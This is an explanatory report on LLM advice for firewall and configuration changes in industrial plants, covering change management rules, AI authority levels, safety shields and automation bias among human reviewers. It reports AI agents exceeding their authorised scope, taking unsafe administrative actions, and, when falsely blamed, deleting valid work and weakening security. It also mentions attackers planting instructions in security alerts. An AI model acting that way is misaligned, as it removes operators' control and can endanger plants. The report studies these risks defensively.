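A rule can be valid but do something other than what the engineer wanted. Suppose an engineer at the water utility asks for a rule that lets the historian read the tank level from a PLC. The LLM opens port 502 from the historian to the PLC, and the readings arrive. But Modbus carries commands on the same port as readings, so an intruder who takes over the historian can start the pump. Limiting the historian to read access, as the engineer wanted, requires a firewall that inspects the contents of each message.

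*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) lists details that a correct firewall configuration depends on, including object names, zone definitions, rule order and system defaults. Rule order matters because many firewalls apply the first rule that matches. If an LLM adds a valid rule that admits a standby server but places it below a rule that blocks all other traffic, the new rule has no effect.

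The best measurement comes from a related task, writing rules that tell intrusion detection systems when to raise an alert about a known attack. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had ten security experts judge rules written by LLMs. Large models consistently produced valid syntax, but the experts considered the rules only partly fit for use. Many were too general, and 12 percent of cases contained logic errors. The sample is small (the researchers contacted 137 people), and the rules were for ordinary rather than industrial networks. A similar logic error would often do more harm in a firewall, where it can block a control server, than in a detection system, where it leads to a missed attack or a false alarm.

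More capable models won't necessarily solve this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's assessment, drawn partly from other users' reactions, but it fits the historian example, where the task was not technically difficult and the engineer didn't say "read only".

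### Correct diagnoses with harmful remedies

An advisory system may identify a real weakness and still recommend something that damages the plant. If a PLC runs vulnerable firmware, installing the new version immediately is a natural recommendation. But the update restarts the PLC, which may stop the pump while the tank is nearly empty. The same kind of mistake, made without any AI, led to the fire in NASA's oven.

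Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 sources and found comparatively strong evidence for using AI to retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much thinner evidence for using it to change configurations. *RAIL Guard* (2026) provides one of the few measurements of harmful actions, from tests of AI agents on several kinds of office and IT work. Without safeguards, the agents took unsafe actions in 21.5 percent of system administration cases, about twice the average across all the work tested. Automatic checks before each action, with a chance for the agent to revise its plan, reduced this only to 16.5 percent. The tests did not involve control equipment, and an action that is safe on a Linux server may be unsafe on a PLC, so the rate in a plant could be higher.

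A person can also talk an AI agent out of a correct remedy. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that are falsely accused of error after doing a job properly. Some restored an older, defective state, deleted valid work or weakened security. In what the study calls cascading remediation, the first unnecessary correction prompted others. In one scenario, misleading notes made the agent appear responsible for a double booking, and the harmful response was to delete a valid reminder and then announce a false cancellation. At a plant, an operator might wrongly blame a new firewall rule for a frozen screen. An agent that accepts the blame could remove the rule, then open other ports when the screen stays frozen, leaving the network less secure than it was before anyone asked for advice.

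### Claims of compliance without evidence

Reports also contain errors, even when nobody changes a device. *AspisAI* (2026), a proposed system for automated compliance checks, includes a worked example about secure login. Two of the three required conditions hold, but the protection covers only 85 percent of the systems because one database is waiting for an upgrade. An LLM could summarise this as "secure login is in place", which is mostly accurate but would mislead an auditor. If that database is the plant's historian, the summary omits the fact the plant's engineers most need.

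A model may rely on the wrong kind of evidence. *ReCon* (2026) compares the verdicts of eight open models with those of human experts on 93 security controls, using organisations' written policies. A policy records what staff are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do. NASA's control environments had shared logins, but a model that had read only a policy requiring individual accounts could have marked them as compliant. Experts who read the same policy could have made the same error, so their agreement with the model would not expose it.

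The weak scores on IEC 62443 also matter because a plant that claims to comply has to apply the standard's formal definitions. A model that confuses two of them can write a convincing paragraph about a requirement the plant doesn't meet.

### Recognising an AI error in a plant

An AI agent can cause harm by going beyond what someone authorised. OpenAI built a test of this behaviour in ordinary IT, based on what it calls "the Hugging Face incident" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a plant, it is easy to set an impossible task by accident. For example, an agent may be told to remove a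 weakness from a controller when the supplier has issued no patch. It cannot complete that task unless its instructions let it stop and report that there is no fix.

When advice does disrupt a plant, the staff may not realise that the advice was the cause. Dragos reports that 30 percent of its incident response cases in 2025 began with an operational problem that the owner couldn't explain, and that 82 percent of organisations had no clear criteria for when such a problem should prompt a security investigation. The company warns that owners without monitoring already in place can't tell whether the cause was an attack, an equipment failure, an AI error or an authorised change. Counts of AI-caused incidents are therefore likely to be too low. At the water utility, the failover might come a year after someone approved the firewall rule. The operators would see the primary server fail and the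 standby appear to fail too, and would probably start by inspecting the standby.

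## Who approves a change, and what may be applied without approval

The firewall rule for the pump controller has no effect until someone applies it. In most plants, a change first goes through change management, and in December 2025 CISA and its partners told operators to put AI advice through the same procedure. Each of the several people involved can judge only some of what matters. Some security specialists want software to apply certain changes without approval at the time.

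### From ticket to record

Procedures differ between plants, and at a small utility one person may do several of these jobs. A typical division looks like this:

| Step | Who usually decides | What they can judge | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket (the written request) | Security analyst | Whether the weakness is real | How the process depends on the connection |
| Technical basis | Security team and control engineer | Whether the change would fix the weakness | Whether the data behind it are complete |
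| Affected devices | Control engineer | Which equipment uses the controller | Equipment that nobody documented |
| Safety review | Process or safety engineer | What happens if operators lose the pump | Whether a firewall rule could cause that |
| Test plan | Control engineer, sometimes with the supplier | Whether the test covers start-up and failover | Conditions that nobody thinks to test |
| Approval | Operations manager, for the asset owner | Whether the plant can accept the remaining risk | Most of the technical detail |
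| Maintenance window | Shift supervisor | Whether the plant can take the change today | What the change may do months later |
| Record | Whoever applied the change | What they changed and when | Which later faults it will cause |

In the pump example, the list of affected devices offers the best chance of catching the flaw. A control engineer who knows the site would add the standby server and ask for a failover test. But if the advisory system also fills in the ticket, it will list only the primary server and the PLC, because it works from the same incomplete inventory. The safety engineer then reviews a change that seems to leave the operators' control of the pump intact. The test confirms that the primary server can still poll the PLC, and the manager receives a completed form that omits the standby server.

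So the list of affected devices needs a source other than the advisory system, such as the network drawings, the failover procedure or an engineer who writes a list before reading the AI's. Adding more approvers at the end would help less, because they would all read the same form.

### The rules that require a procedure

The US process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, sets out the procedure most plainly. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued it in 1992 and last amended it in 2013. It covers processes that involve highly hazardous chemicals, so it applies to many refineries but not normally to a pump that fills a water tank. Paragraph (l) requires the employer to have a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any change, the employer has to consider:

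- the technical basis for it
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed to operating procedures
- the time period it needs
- who has to authorise it

The employer also has to inform and train the affected workers before the process restarts. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a failed part for an equivalent one. If the invented utility had followed this list, someone checking the operating procedures would have opened the failover procedure, which the advisory system never received.

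The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the electricity grid, and CIP-010 covers configuration changes. The version in force, CIP-010-4, requires a utility to record a baseline of the software, open ports and patches on each covered system, authorise any change to that baseline, and check afterwards that its security controls still work. The utility must also test changes to the systems with the highest impact on the grid before applying them.

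In March 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved eleven revised standards, including CIP-010-5, which will replace the current version. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that they allow for virtual machines, software copies of computers that can move between physical servers and so don't suit a procedure based only on fixed baselines. The new standards become mandatory in 2028, but utilities may adopt them early on set dates, the first of which is six months after the order took effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the effective date as 26 May 2026, so the first utilities could have switched in late November.

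NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires a utility to authorise any change that alters how a security control behaves, including changes to network access. For high-impact systems, the utility must test the change first, except in defined emergencies. It can test in an environment as close as possible to the real one, or in the real one if it takes care to limit the effects. It must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

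Under CIP-010-5, a utility can authorise a program once and let it make changes of an agreed kind, since NERC's examples of acceptable evidence include "change records authorizing systems to automate changes". The standard's required test covers security controls but not the industrial process. If an AI recommends a firewall rule that blocks a standby server, the rule could pass the test because it makes a security control stricter. The utility could then lose control of its equipment at the next failover, unless its other procedures cover that case.

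IEC 62443 divides the duties by role. Part 2-1, revised in 2024, covers the asset owner's security programme. Part 2-4, revised in 2023, covers service providers, meaning the integrators and maintenance firms that work on the plant's systems. Part 4-1 covers how suppliers develop their products and handle security flaws in them. Part 2-3 covers patches. According to Tran's *Why Ungoverned Autonomous Security Decisions Are a Liability in Critical Infrastructure*, it also defines who authorises patches and configuration changes.

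In practice, the supplier states which patches work with its controller, the asset owner decides whether and when to install them, and the service provider installs them as agreed. The vendor of an advisory system is a supplier if it sells the software and a service provider if its staff operate it for the plant, but in either case the asset owner still decides.

### Who signs a report that an AI drafted

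An LLM can draft a compliance report, but the organisation that runs the plant is responsible for it. OSHA's process-safety rule requires employers to certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their compliance. At least one person "knowledgeable in the process" must conduct the audit, and the employer must document a response to every finding.

Under the grid standards, too, utilities remain responsible for demonstrating compliance even when another company does the work, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's briefing. A utility that cannot do so will often be found non-compliant, and auditors on site may need a vendor's documents overnight. CIP-003, a companion standard, requires each utility to name a senior manager responsible for its security programme. FERC approved a new version of it in March 2026, according to the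 Federal Register (2026).

That manager can judge whether qualified people checked the report, but can't personally check the firmware on several hundred controllers. If the LLM has left out a database that still lacks secure login, signing the report won't reveal the omission. An engineer who knows the plant has to compare each statement with the underlying list of systems before the manager signs. Even this check would not expose the flaw in the pump example, because a report stating that the utility had restricted access to the pump controller would be true.

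The new grid standards let a utility decide for itself that an old device cannot do what a standard requires, and choose another protection. FERC was concerned that nobody outside the utility would know about these exceptions, so it ordered NERC to set criteria and require reports. FERC did not require approval of each exception. An LLM can easily write a persuasive case for an exception, so the supporting tests matter more than the wording.

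### Three levels of authority

How much review a change needs also depends on what the AI may do with its own advice. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, define three levels of authority as part of a framework that puts an LLM's proposed actions through a series of pass-or-fail checks:

- Advisory (A0): the model may explain, set priorities, and suggest that someone verify a fact or escalate a problem. It may not issue an executable instruction that operates the plant.
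- Supervised (A1): the model may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, provided the plant's procedure allows them at that point.
- Constrained autonomous (A2): the model may propose actions from a predefined set and within fixed operating limits. The definition still uses the word "propose", but the name implies that software checks replace a person's approval of each action.

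The hypothetical utility's system operates at the supervised level because it writes a complete firewall rule for someone to approve. At the advisory level, it would have reported that the PLC accepts commands from any address and suggested that someone find out which machines need access. That would have been less convenient, but the person checking might have found the standby server.

The plant can narrow the model's authority during an incident, for instance when sensor data become unreliable, but the model cannot widen it by arguing that the situation requires more. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid answers, so the model does not have to propose a fix when none is available. One test case, set in a distillation column, requires the model to escalate because the direct remedy exceeds its authority.

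ADMITBench is a research tool with two plant profiles so far. Misra and colleagues state that a pass does not authorize deployment, which still requires site review, management of change and accountable human approval.

### Approving actions in advance

A plant that wants to use the third level has to decide which actions to allow. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, October 2026) describes how it might do so. In its design, ADS-OT, a program learns in simulation how to respond to signs of an attack. It may suggest more logging, stricter logins, decoy files or tighter network boundaries. A separate layer of software and people decides whether to apply each suggestion.

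The approval rules are based on a catalogue of actions that staff write before the system goes live. Each entry lists the equipment the action touches, its security benefit, its side effects on operations, the approval it needs, its maximum duration, how to undo it and what to record. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough to include, but "Block suspicious traffic" is not, because it leaves open which machines, which protocol, how long and who approves. Some actions in the catalogue still need approval each time, so the program may not take an action just because it is listed.

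The time limit can greatly reduce the risk of blocking a needed failover. If the primary server fails at random once a year on average, as before, a permanent rule that blocks the standby server has a 63 percent chance of doing so within a year (1 − e^(−1)). If the same rule expires after 30 minutes, the chance is about 1 in 17,500. During an attack, however, failovers aren't random. Staff may shut down the primary server because they suspect an intruder, which is when they most need the standby.

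An independent program, the safety shield, blocks forbidden actions. Let b be the system's current estimate of the state of the plant and the attack, and π(b) the action that the learned program proposes. The shield, Σ, returns 1 if the action meets every fixed constraint. The system then executes:

π(b) if Σ(π(b), b) = 1, and otherwise a_safe,

where a_safe is a fallback such as leaving all settings as they are. The learned program also loses points for unsafe actions during training, but Ghanem does not rely on this, because a penalty discourages an action without preventing it. The shield should also be simpler and more cautious than the program it checks.

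The actions the shield blocks include scans of fragile PLCs, unauthorised changes to safety instrumented systems, changes to network boundaries during an emergency unless someone approved them beforehand, and any action that delays control traffic beyond a set limit. In Ghanem's simulation, no strategy could block a critical connection without approval. That constraint would have stopped an automatic version of the pump rule only if someone had listed the standby server's connection as critical, and a list built from the same 30-day recording would have left it out.

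The paper also calls for a responsibility matrix for each class of action. The matrix names who does the work (responsible), who answers for the result (accountable), whom they ask first (consulted) and whom they tell (informed). The accountable party has to be a person. Ghanem does not give a completed matrix, but for the pump rule, the control engineer might be responsible and the operations manager accountable. They would consult the security team and a safety engineer first, and inform the operators on shift.

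In the recommended rollout, the system first acts only as an adviser, while staff record which suggestions they accept or reject. Automation comes last and covers only passive, reversible actions, such as temporary extra logging or decoys in isolated places. High-impact actions still need approval unless the plant has authorised them in advance for a specific emergency.

Ghanem tested ADS-OT on a simulated factory with 74 devices and 1,000 attacks. The attacker affected the process in 24.7 percent of attacks against the existing defences, 7.1 percent against rules that responded at fixed thresholds, and 3.3 percent against ADS-OT. ADS-OT also raised 11 false alarms a day, compared with 22 for the threshold rules. These results depend on reliable monitoring data, which many plants lack. The main results table doesn't include interruptions to production. All the defences had the same safety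 constraints, so the comparison can't show how much harm the shield prevented. The experiment is therefore better evidence that quick responses stop attacks than that they are safe for the plant.

### Two systems with short lists of actions

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a system in which an LLM responds to security alerts by choosing an action from a fixed list and supplying its target, such as the address to block. The LLM can choose to block an address, stop a program, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script that staff have prepared, but it never writes a command. Other software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, then fills in a prepared command and checks the result before sending it.

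The team also added a filter to detect alerts in which an attacker has planted instructions to the LLM. It raised the share of malicious inputs caught from 25 to 94.5 percent, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. The 11 inputs that got through could at most have led the LLM to choose a bad action from the list. In a live exercise, the team observed two kinds of error, imprecise targets and drift away from the intended action, and the system stopped both.

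The format check would not stop the LLM from blocking a plant's standby control server, because the server's address is valid. Koutidis and colleagues have not measured the system in an industrial deployment. They advise running it with human approval or a delay, partly because the filter raised the median response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds. They read NIST's guide and IEC 62443 as already restricting automated responses in a plant to actions that operators have vetted.

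Even a shorter list of actions can be dangerous. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, September 2026) describes an agent with seven options that protects an emulated network of three supervisory computers and two PLCs controlling water tanks. The agent can do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset restarts the machine, replaces its credentials and changes its network address, and it can briefly interrupt operations.

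Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network messages and updates its estimate of how far the intrusion has gone. It never observes the intruder directly. The best version performed nearly as well as one with access to the true state of the network. Its estimates depend, however, on a model of how the attacker behaves, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*. The researchers collected 40,000 measurements over 14 days, while a full model of the traffic would have needed about 100 million.

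Training penalizes the agent for each reset, which discourages needless ones. But Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work, and they have not studied whether the agent works on other networks or against other types of attack.

A reset can also conflict with earlier changes. Suppose the invented utility used such an agent alongside its new firewall rule. The agent resets the primary control server, which comes back with a new address, and the firewall now blocks that server too. A reviewer could have approved both changes without noticing the conflict, because the risk comes from their combination. A catalogue entry for the reset would need to list the firewall rules that depend on the server's address.

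### The dispute over speed

The case for acting without approval rests on how fast attacks have become. Booz Allen's *Rewiring Cyber for AI Speed* describes simulations in which a traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from an alert to the incident commander's approval, while an automated attacker took complete control of the network's accounts and computers in six minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports another Booz Allen test, in which AI models went from a breach at the edge of an isolated laboratory network to its industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, told reporters that if AI only augments people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe" (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026).

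Booz Allen sells cyber defence, and these are its own simulations. Still, if they are roughly right, faster approval would not solve the problem, because even a ten-minute approval would come too late against a six-minute attack. Staff would have to make the decision before the attack.

Tran takes the opposing view, arguing that in a plant an unreviewed change at the wrong moment is itself an incident, and that an automated system may not detect that a production run is under way. An attacker who took over such a system could use its authority to change many sites at once. Tran adds that "the system decided" is not an adequate record of authorisation for an auditor. Tran's employer, OPSWAT, sells a management platform in which an administrator starts every action, so it too has a commercial interest. Human involvement does not guarantee that a change is safe, since people made the changes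 that led to the NASA fire and, according to NIST, the Hatch shutdown.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Tran accepts automated workflows with built-in approval rules and audit trails, and Ghanem keeps human approval for high-impact actions. The remaining dispute is mostly about which actions need human approval.

| Action | Cost of waiting | Harm if it is wrong | Authority that fits |
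|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logging at a network gateway | Lost evidence | More storage and analyst work | Automatic, with a time limit |
| Ending an outside remote-access session | An intruder may stay connected | A supplier loses access, perhaps during a repair | Automatic if the owner approved it in advance |
| Blocking a control server from a PLC | An intruder on the server can still send commands | Operators may lose sight or control of equipment | Approval by the operators on shift |
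| Installing a patch | The weakness stays open | A restart or a fault stops the process | Full change management |
| Changing control logic | Usually small, if other protections hold | Equipment behaves wrongly | Full change management with a safety review |

For extra logging, speed is clearly more important than prior approval, because a good record of the first minutes of an attack may be impossible to get later, and staff can delete logs they don't need. However, while a gateway can usually handle more logging, an old PLC with little spare memory may not.

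Blocking a connection is the hard case because the harm depends on which connection it is. Cutting the link between the office and the plant could stop an intruder within seconds, and the PLCs would keep running the process. It is a good candidate for approval in advance, but only if the plant has practised running without the link, because a control system can depend on an office computer, as Hatch's apparently did. A connection inside the plant, such as the one from the standby server to the pump controller, may carry the only commands that operators can send.

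Speed is a weak reason to skip review when the change is preventive. The pump rule was meant to reduce a weakness that had probably existed for years, and there was no sign that an intruder was about to exploit that weakness. Taking a week to ask the control engineers would have done little harm. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, published on 1 December 2026, makes a related argument. It reports that, according to a CISA alert from the day before, the new AI attack tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics or the weaknesses they exploit. It also cites a count of 134,000 industrial control hosts reachable from the internet. Plants can't install patches within three days, so Ampyx advises them to take control systems off the open internet and put them behind a single managed entry point. Owners can plan and test that kind of change long before an attack.

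The argument for review is strongest for changes to control logic. Staff rarely need a new pump program during an attack, because they can usually block the intruder's access or run the pump by hand. They may need to restore a saved copy if someone has tampered with the program, but even then the operators need to know whether the tank is full before the pump restarts. If the PLC's key switch is in "Run", someone may have to walk to the cabinet anyway, and can call the control room before turning the key.

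## How well people catch flawed recommendations

An approval protects a plant only if the approver can tell a bad proposal from a good one, and people are worse at this when a machine has already given an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems the machine didn't flag (errors of omission). At the hypothetical water utility, approving the firewall rule would be an error of commission, and failing to ask about a standby server because the inventory doesn't list one would be an error of omission.

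The idea of automation bias comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes flight simulations in which pilots followed wrong automated recommendations even when other evidence contradicted them. Some had said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but did so in the simulator. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) linked automation bias to complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Control engineers are in this position when they review AI proposals between equipment faults.

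### Experiments with wrong advice

The closest experiment to a security review at a plant tested professional analysts on email. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 analysts to sort 25 reported emails each into malicious and harmless. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent tested. A group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short rationale, while 52 worked without AI. The other 59 received the emails in the order the agent chose but knew nothing about the agent. The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted two wrong verdicts (8 percent) in each analyst's set and gave them plausible rationales.

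| The agent's verdict | Emails per analyst | Analysts correct with AI | Analysts correct without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 4 | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly | 19 | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 1 | 54% | 83% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 1 | 46% | 52% |

These figures imply that analysts judged about 83 percent of the emails correctly with the agent and 68 percent without it. But when the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, 46 percent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17 percent of those working alone. When the agent labeled a harmless email malicious, its verdict had no statistically significant effect, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected with only one such email per person.

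The analysts had good reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that its "harmless" verdicts were right 95 percent of the time, and 19 of the 20 they saw were. With the agent's help, the average analyst gave about four more correct answers on the harmless emails and 0.29 fewer on the malicious one. So the help was worth having unless missing a malicious email is more than about 14 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. The ratio could well be higher at a plant, where rejecting a good firewall rule may leave an old weakness open for another month, while approving a bad one can cut operators off from a pump.

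Bono instead recommends that analysts not review emails with "harmless" verdicts, because they mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. Microsoft's product already closes these emails automatically. This may be sensible for email, but the equivalent at a plant would be that nobody checks the controllers an AI lists as needing no attention, so errors of omission would go unnoticed.

Experiments in control rooms have so far tested good advice. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 chemical engineering graduate students ran a simulated formaldehyde plant and dealt with faults such as falling pressure in a methanol tank. Those who received AI suggestions performed better and reported a lower workload. However, the researchers treated the suggestions as optimal and measured performance partly by how far students departed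 from them, so a student who rightly distrusted a suggestion would have scored worse on that measure. The paper is also unclear about whether the AI helped students keep track of the plant. Its abstract reports an improvement, but its introduction warns of a possible decline and of over-reliance. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger experiment on a formaldehyde plant simulator, with four groups of 23 participants, most of them students.

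None of these experiments gave wrong advice to people who run a plant, so the best evidence on experts comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent), they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher than 7 percent.

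An earlier mammography experiment found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to build trust and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. The researchers supplied the suggestions and presented them as the output of a new AI product, so the experiment measured trust in a supposed AI, not the performance of a real one.

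### How far the results carry over

Experienced staff doing their own work probably resist wrong advice better than most of these participants did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. When other studies of this kind did find the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to check anything.

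People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how 1,592 members of the US public and cadets at the West Point military academy identified aircraft with AI advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In a plant, rejecting good security advice leaves a weakness open.

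Air traffic control is perhaps the most encouraging comparison. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers, finds that their current tools are not always dependable but that the work is safe anyway, because controllers learn from daily use and from colleagues on the same watch where each tool fails and how to work around it. An engineer who approves a flawed firewall rule, however, may not discover the problem until a failover a year later. Automation bias will very likely occur in plants too, but the 46 percent figure from the email experiment cannot be applied to PLCs.

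### Why reviewers miss errors

Security teams in offices already receive more alerts than they can read. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and cites a SANS survey in which two-thirds of security teams could not keep up. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 people in such teams, identifies over-reliance on LLMs as a central concern. An advisory system can write a proposal in seconds, so proposals can easily accumulate faster than a plant can add reviewers.

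Reviewers find it hard to stay alert when errors are rare. If 3 percent of suggestions are flawed and an engineer reviews 20 a week, about 54 percent of weeks will contain no flaws (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). The engineer learns from experience that checking usually finds nothing. Stein calls this learned carelessness and argues that a review aid that is 95 percent accurate may do the most damage after its users have stopped checking. By that argument, engineers could check a more accurate advisory system less carefully.

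With a time limit, the pathologists gave up correct judgements about as often as they did without one, but their estimates ended up further from the truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Change-management software could easily create the same problem, for instance by letting users approve a firewall rule with a single button but requiring a written justification to reject it.

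LLMs also write well, which may make readers less wary. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation makes people less likely to work out their own alternative. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study of office work in which fluent help left people feeling that they understood a subject well when they had learned the least.

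Over time, reviewers may lose the skills they need to catch errors. An engineer who no longer writes firewall rules or traces connections by hand gets slower at both, and no one at the plant will notice while the AI is right. Stein expects a similar loss of skill in nuclear safety reviews, where AI could take over routine checks of long documents, but has little direct evidence because regulators have barely begun to use AI this way.

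Some of the evidence on skill is positive. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, 2025), 58 non-experts made fewer errors detecting phishing and intrusions with an LLM's help, and they kept some of the improvement when they later worked alone. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, 2025) found that LLMs made routine security decisions more accurate but increased automation bias, especially among people with low psychological resilience. So the same advisory system may teach a plant's beginners while slowly eroding the skill of its experts.

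Careful reviewers can still miss a flaw if they lack the knowledge to recognise it. A security analyst might review the pump rule without knowing about the standby server, and a process engineer might approve the historian's access to the tank level without realising that it also lets commands through.

### More changes without more reversals

The best evidence against these concerns comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The average developer went from 21 code changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the number of changes each reviewer handled doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. But the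 share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

Other checks may have filled the gap, since automated reviewers covered 84 percent of changes by the end. Or much of the earlier human review may not have been catching serious errors. In either case, a plant could safely reduce some human review, provided its automatic checks and tests are equally good.

He and colleagues say only that they found no sudden drop in quality. Counting reverts misses unnoticed defects, outages, and code that becomes harder to maintain. Reverts work best as a warning sign when people use the changed software constantly and faults show up quickly. A utility that judged firewall changes by whether they were reversed would have recorded the pump rule as a success until the first failover.

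The decline in human review extends beyond one company. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written changes on the code-sharing site GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviews that occur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a smaller difference in open-source AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes that gap. Among the most heavily automated contributors, however, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. A bad change would probably do less harm in most of these projects than at a water utility.

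### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an advisory system makes 1,000 suggestions a year, 3 percent of them are flawed, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of the flawed ones. The reviewer stops 18 of the 30 flawed suggestions and lets 12 through.

A second reviewer helps only by catching flaws that the first one missed. If c₁ is the share of flaws that the first reviewer catches, and c₂ is the share of the remaining flaws that the second catches, the number that pass is

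1,000 × 0.03 × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂).

If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, c₂ is also 60 percent and about 5 flawed suggestions pass (12 × 0.4 = 4.8). If the second reviewer misses exactly the same flaws as the first, c₂ is zero and all 12 pass.

Two reviewers' checks may not be independent even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose 20 of the 30 flaws are visible in the change ticket, and a careful reader catches 90 percent of them. The other 10 are like the missing standby server and can't be found by reading the ticket. One reviewer still catches 18 of the 30, or 60 percent. A second reviewer with the same ticket and the same ability catches only about 2 more. The remaining 10 flawed suggestions pass, and adding more reviewers with the same ticket wouldn't catch them.

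An average catch rate is a poor guide to how much another sign-off would help. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, possibly because each member assumed someone else had checked.

A second review also stops good changes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 970 sound suggestions, one reviewer rejects about 49 of them and two reject about 95 between them. Even if the reviewers are independent, adding the second would avoid about 7 bad changes but delay or lose about 46 good ones. A second review is clearly worthwhile for changes that could stop a pump, but probably not for extra logging at a gateway.

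### Remedies and their evidence

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is one of the best-supported ways to reduce over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Some over-reliance remains, as it did among the pathologists, who had also made their own estimates first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points.

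To decide first on a firewall rule, a reviewer lists the machines that need to reach the controller before opening the AI's proposal. At the invented utility, this would have caught the flaw only if the reviewer knew the site. Deciding first also takes up much of the time the AI was meant to save, so a plant would have to reserve it for changes that can cut off control or stop equipment.

Showing the AI's sources and reasoning does not reliably help people catch flawed recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Stein describes a clinical study in which deliberately biased AI advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

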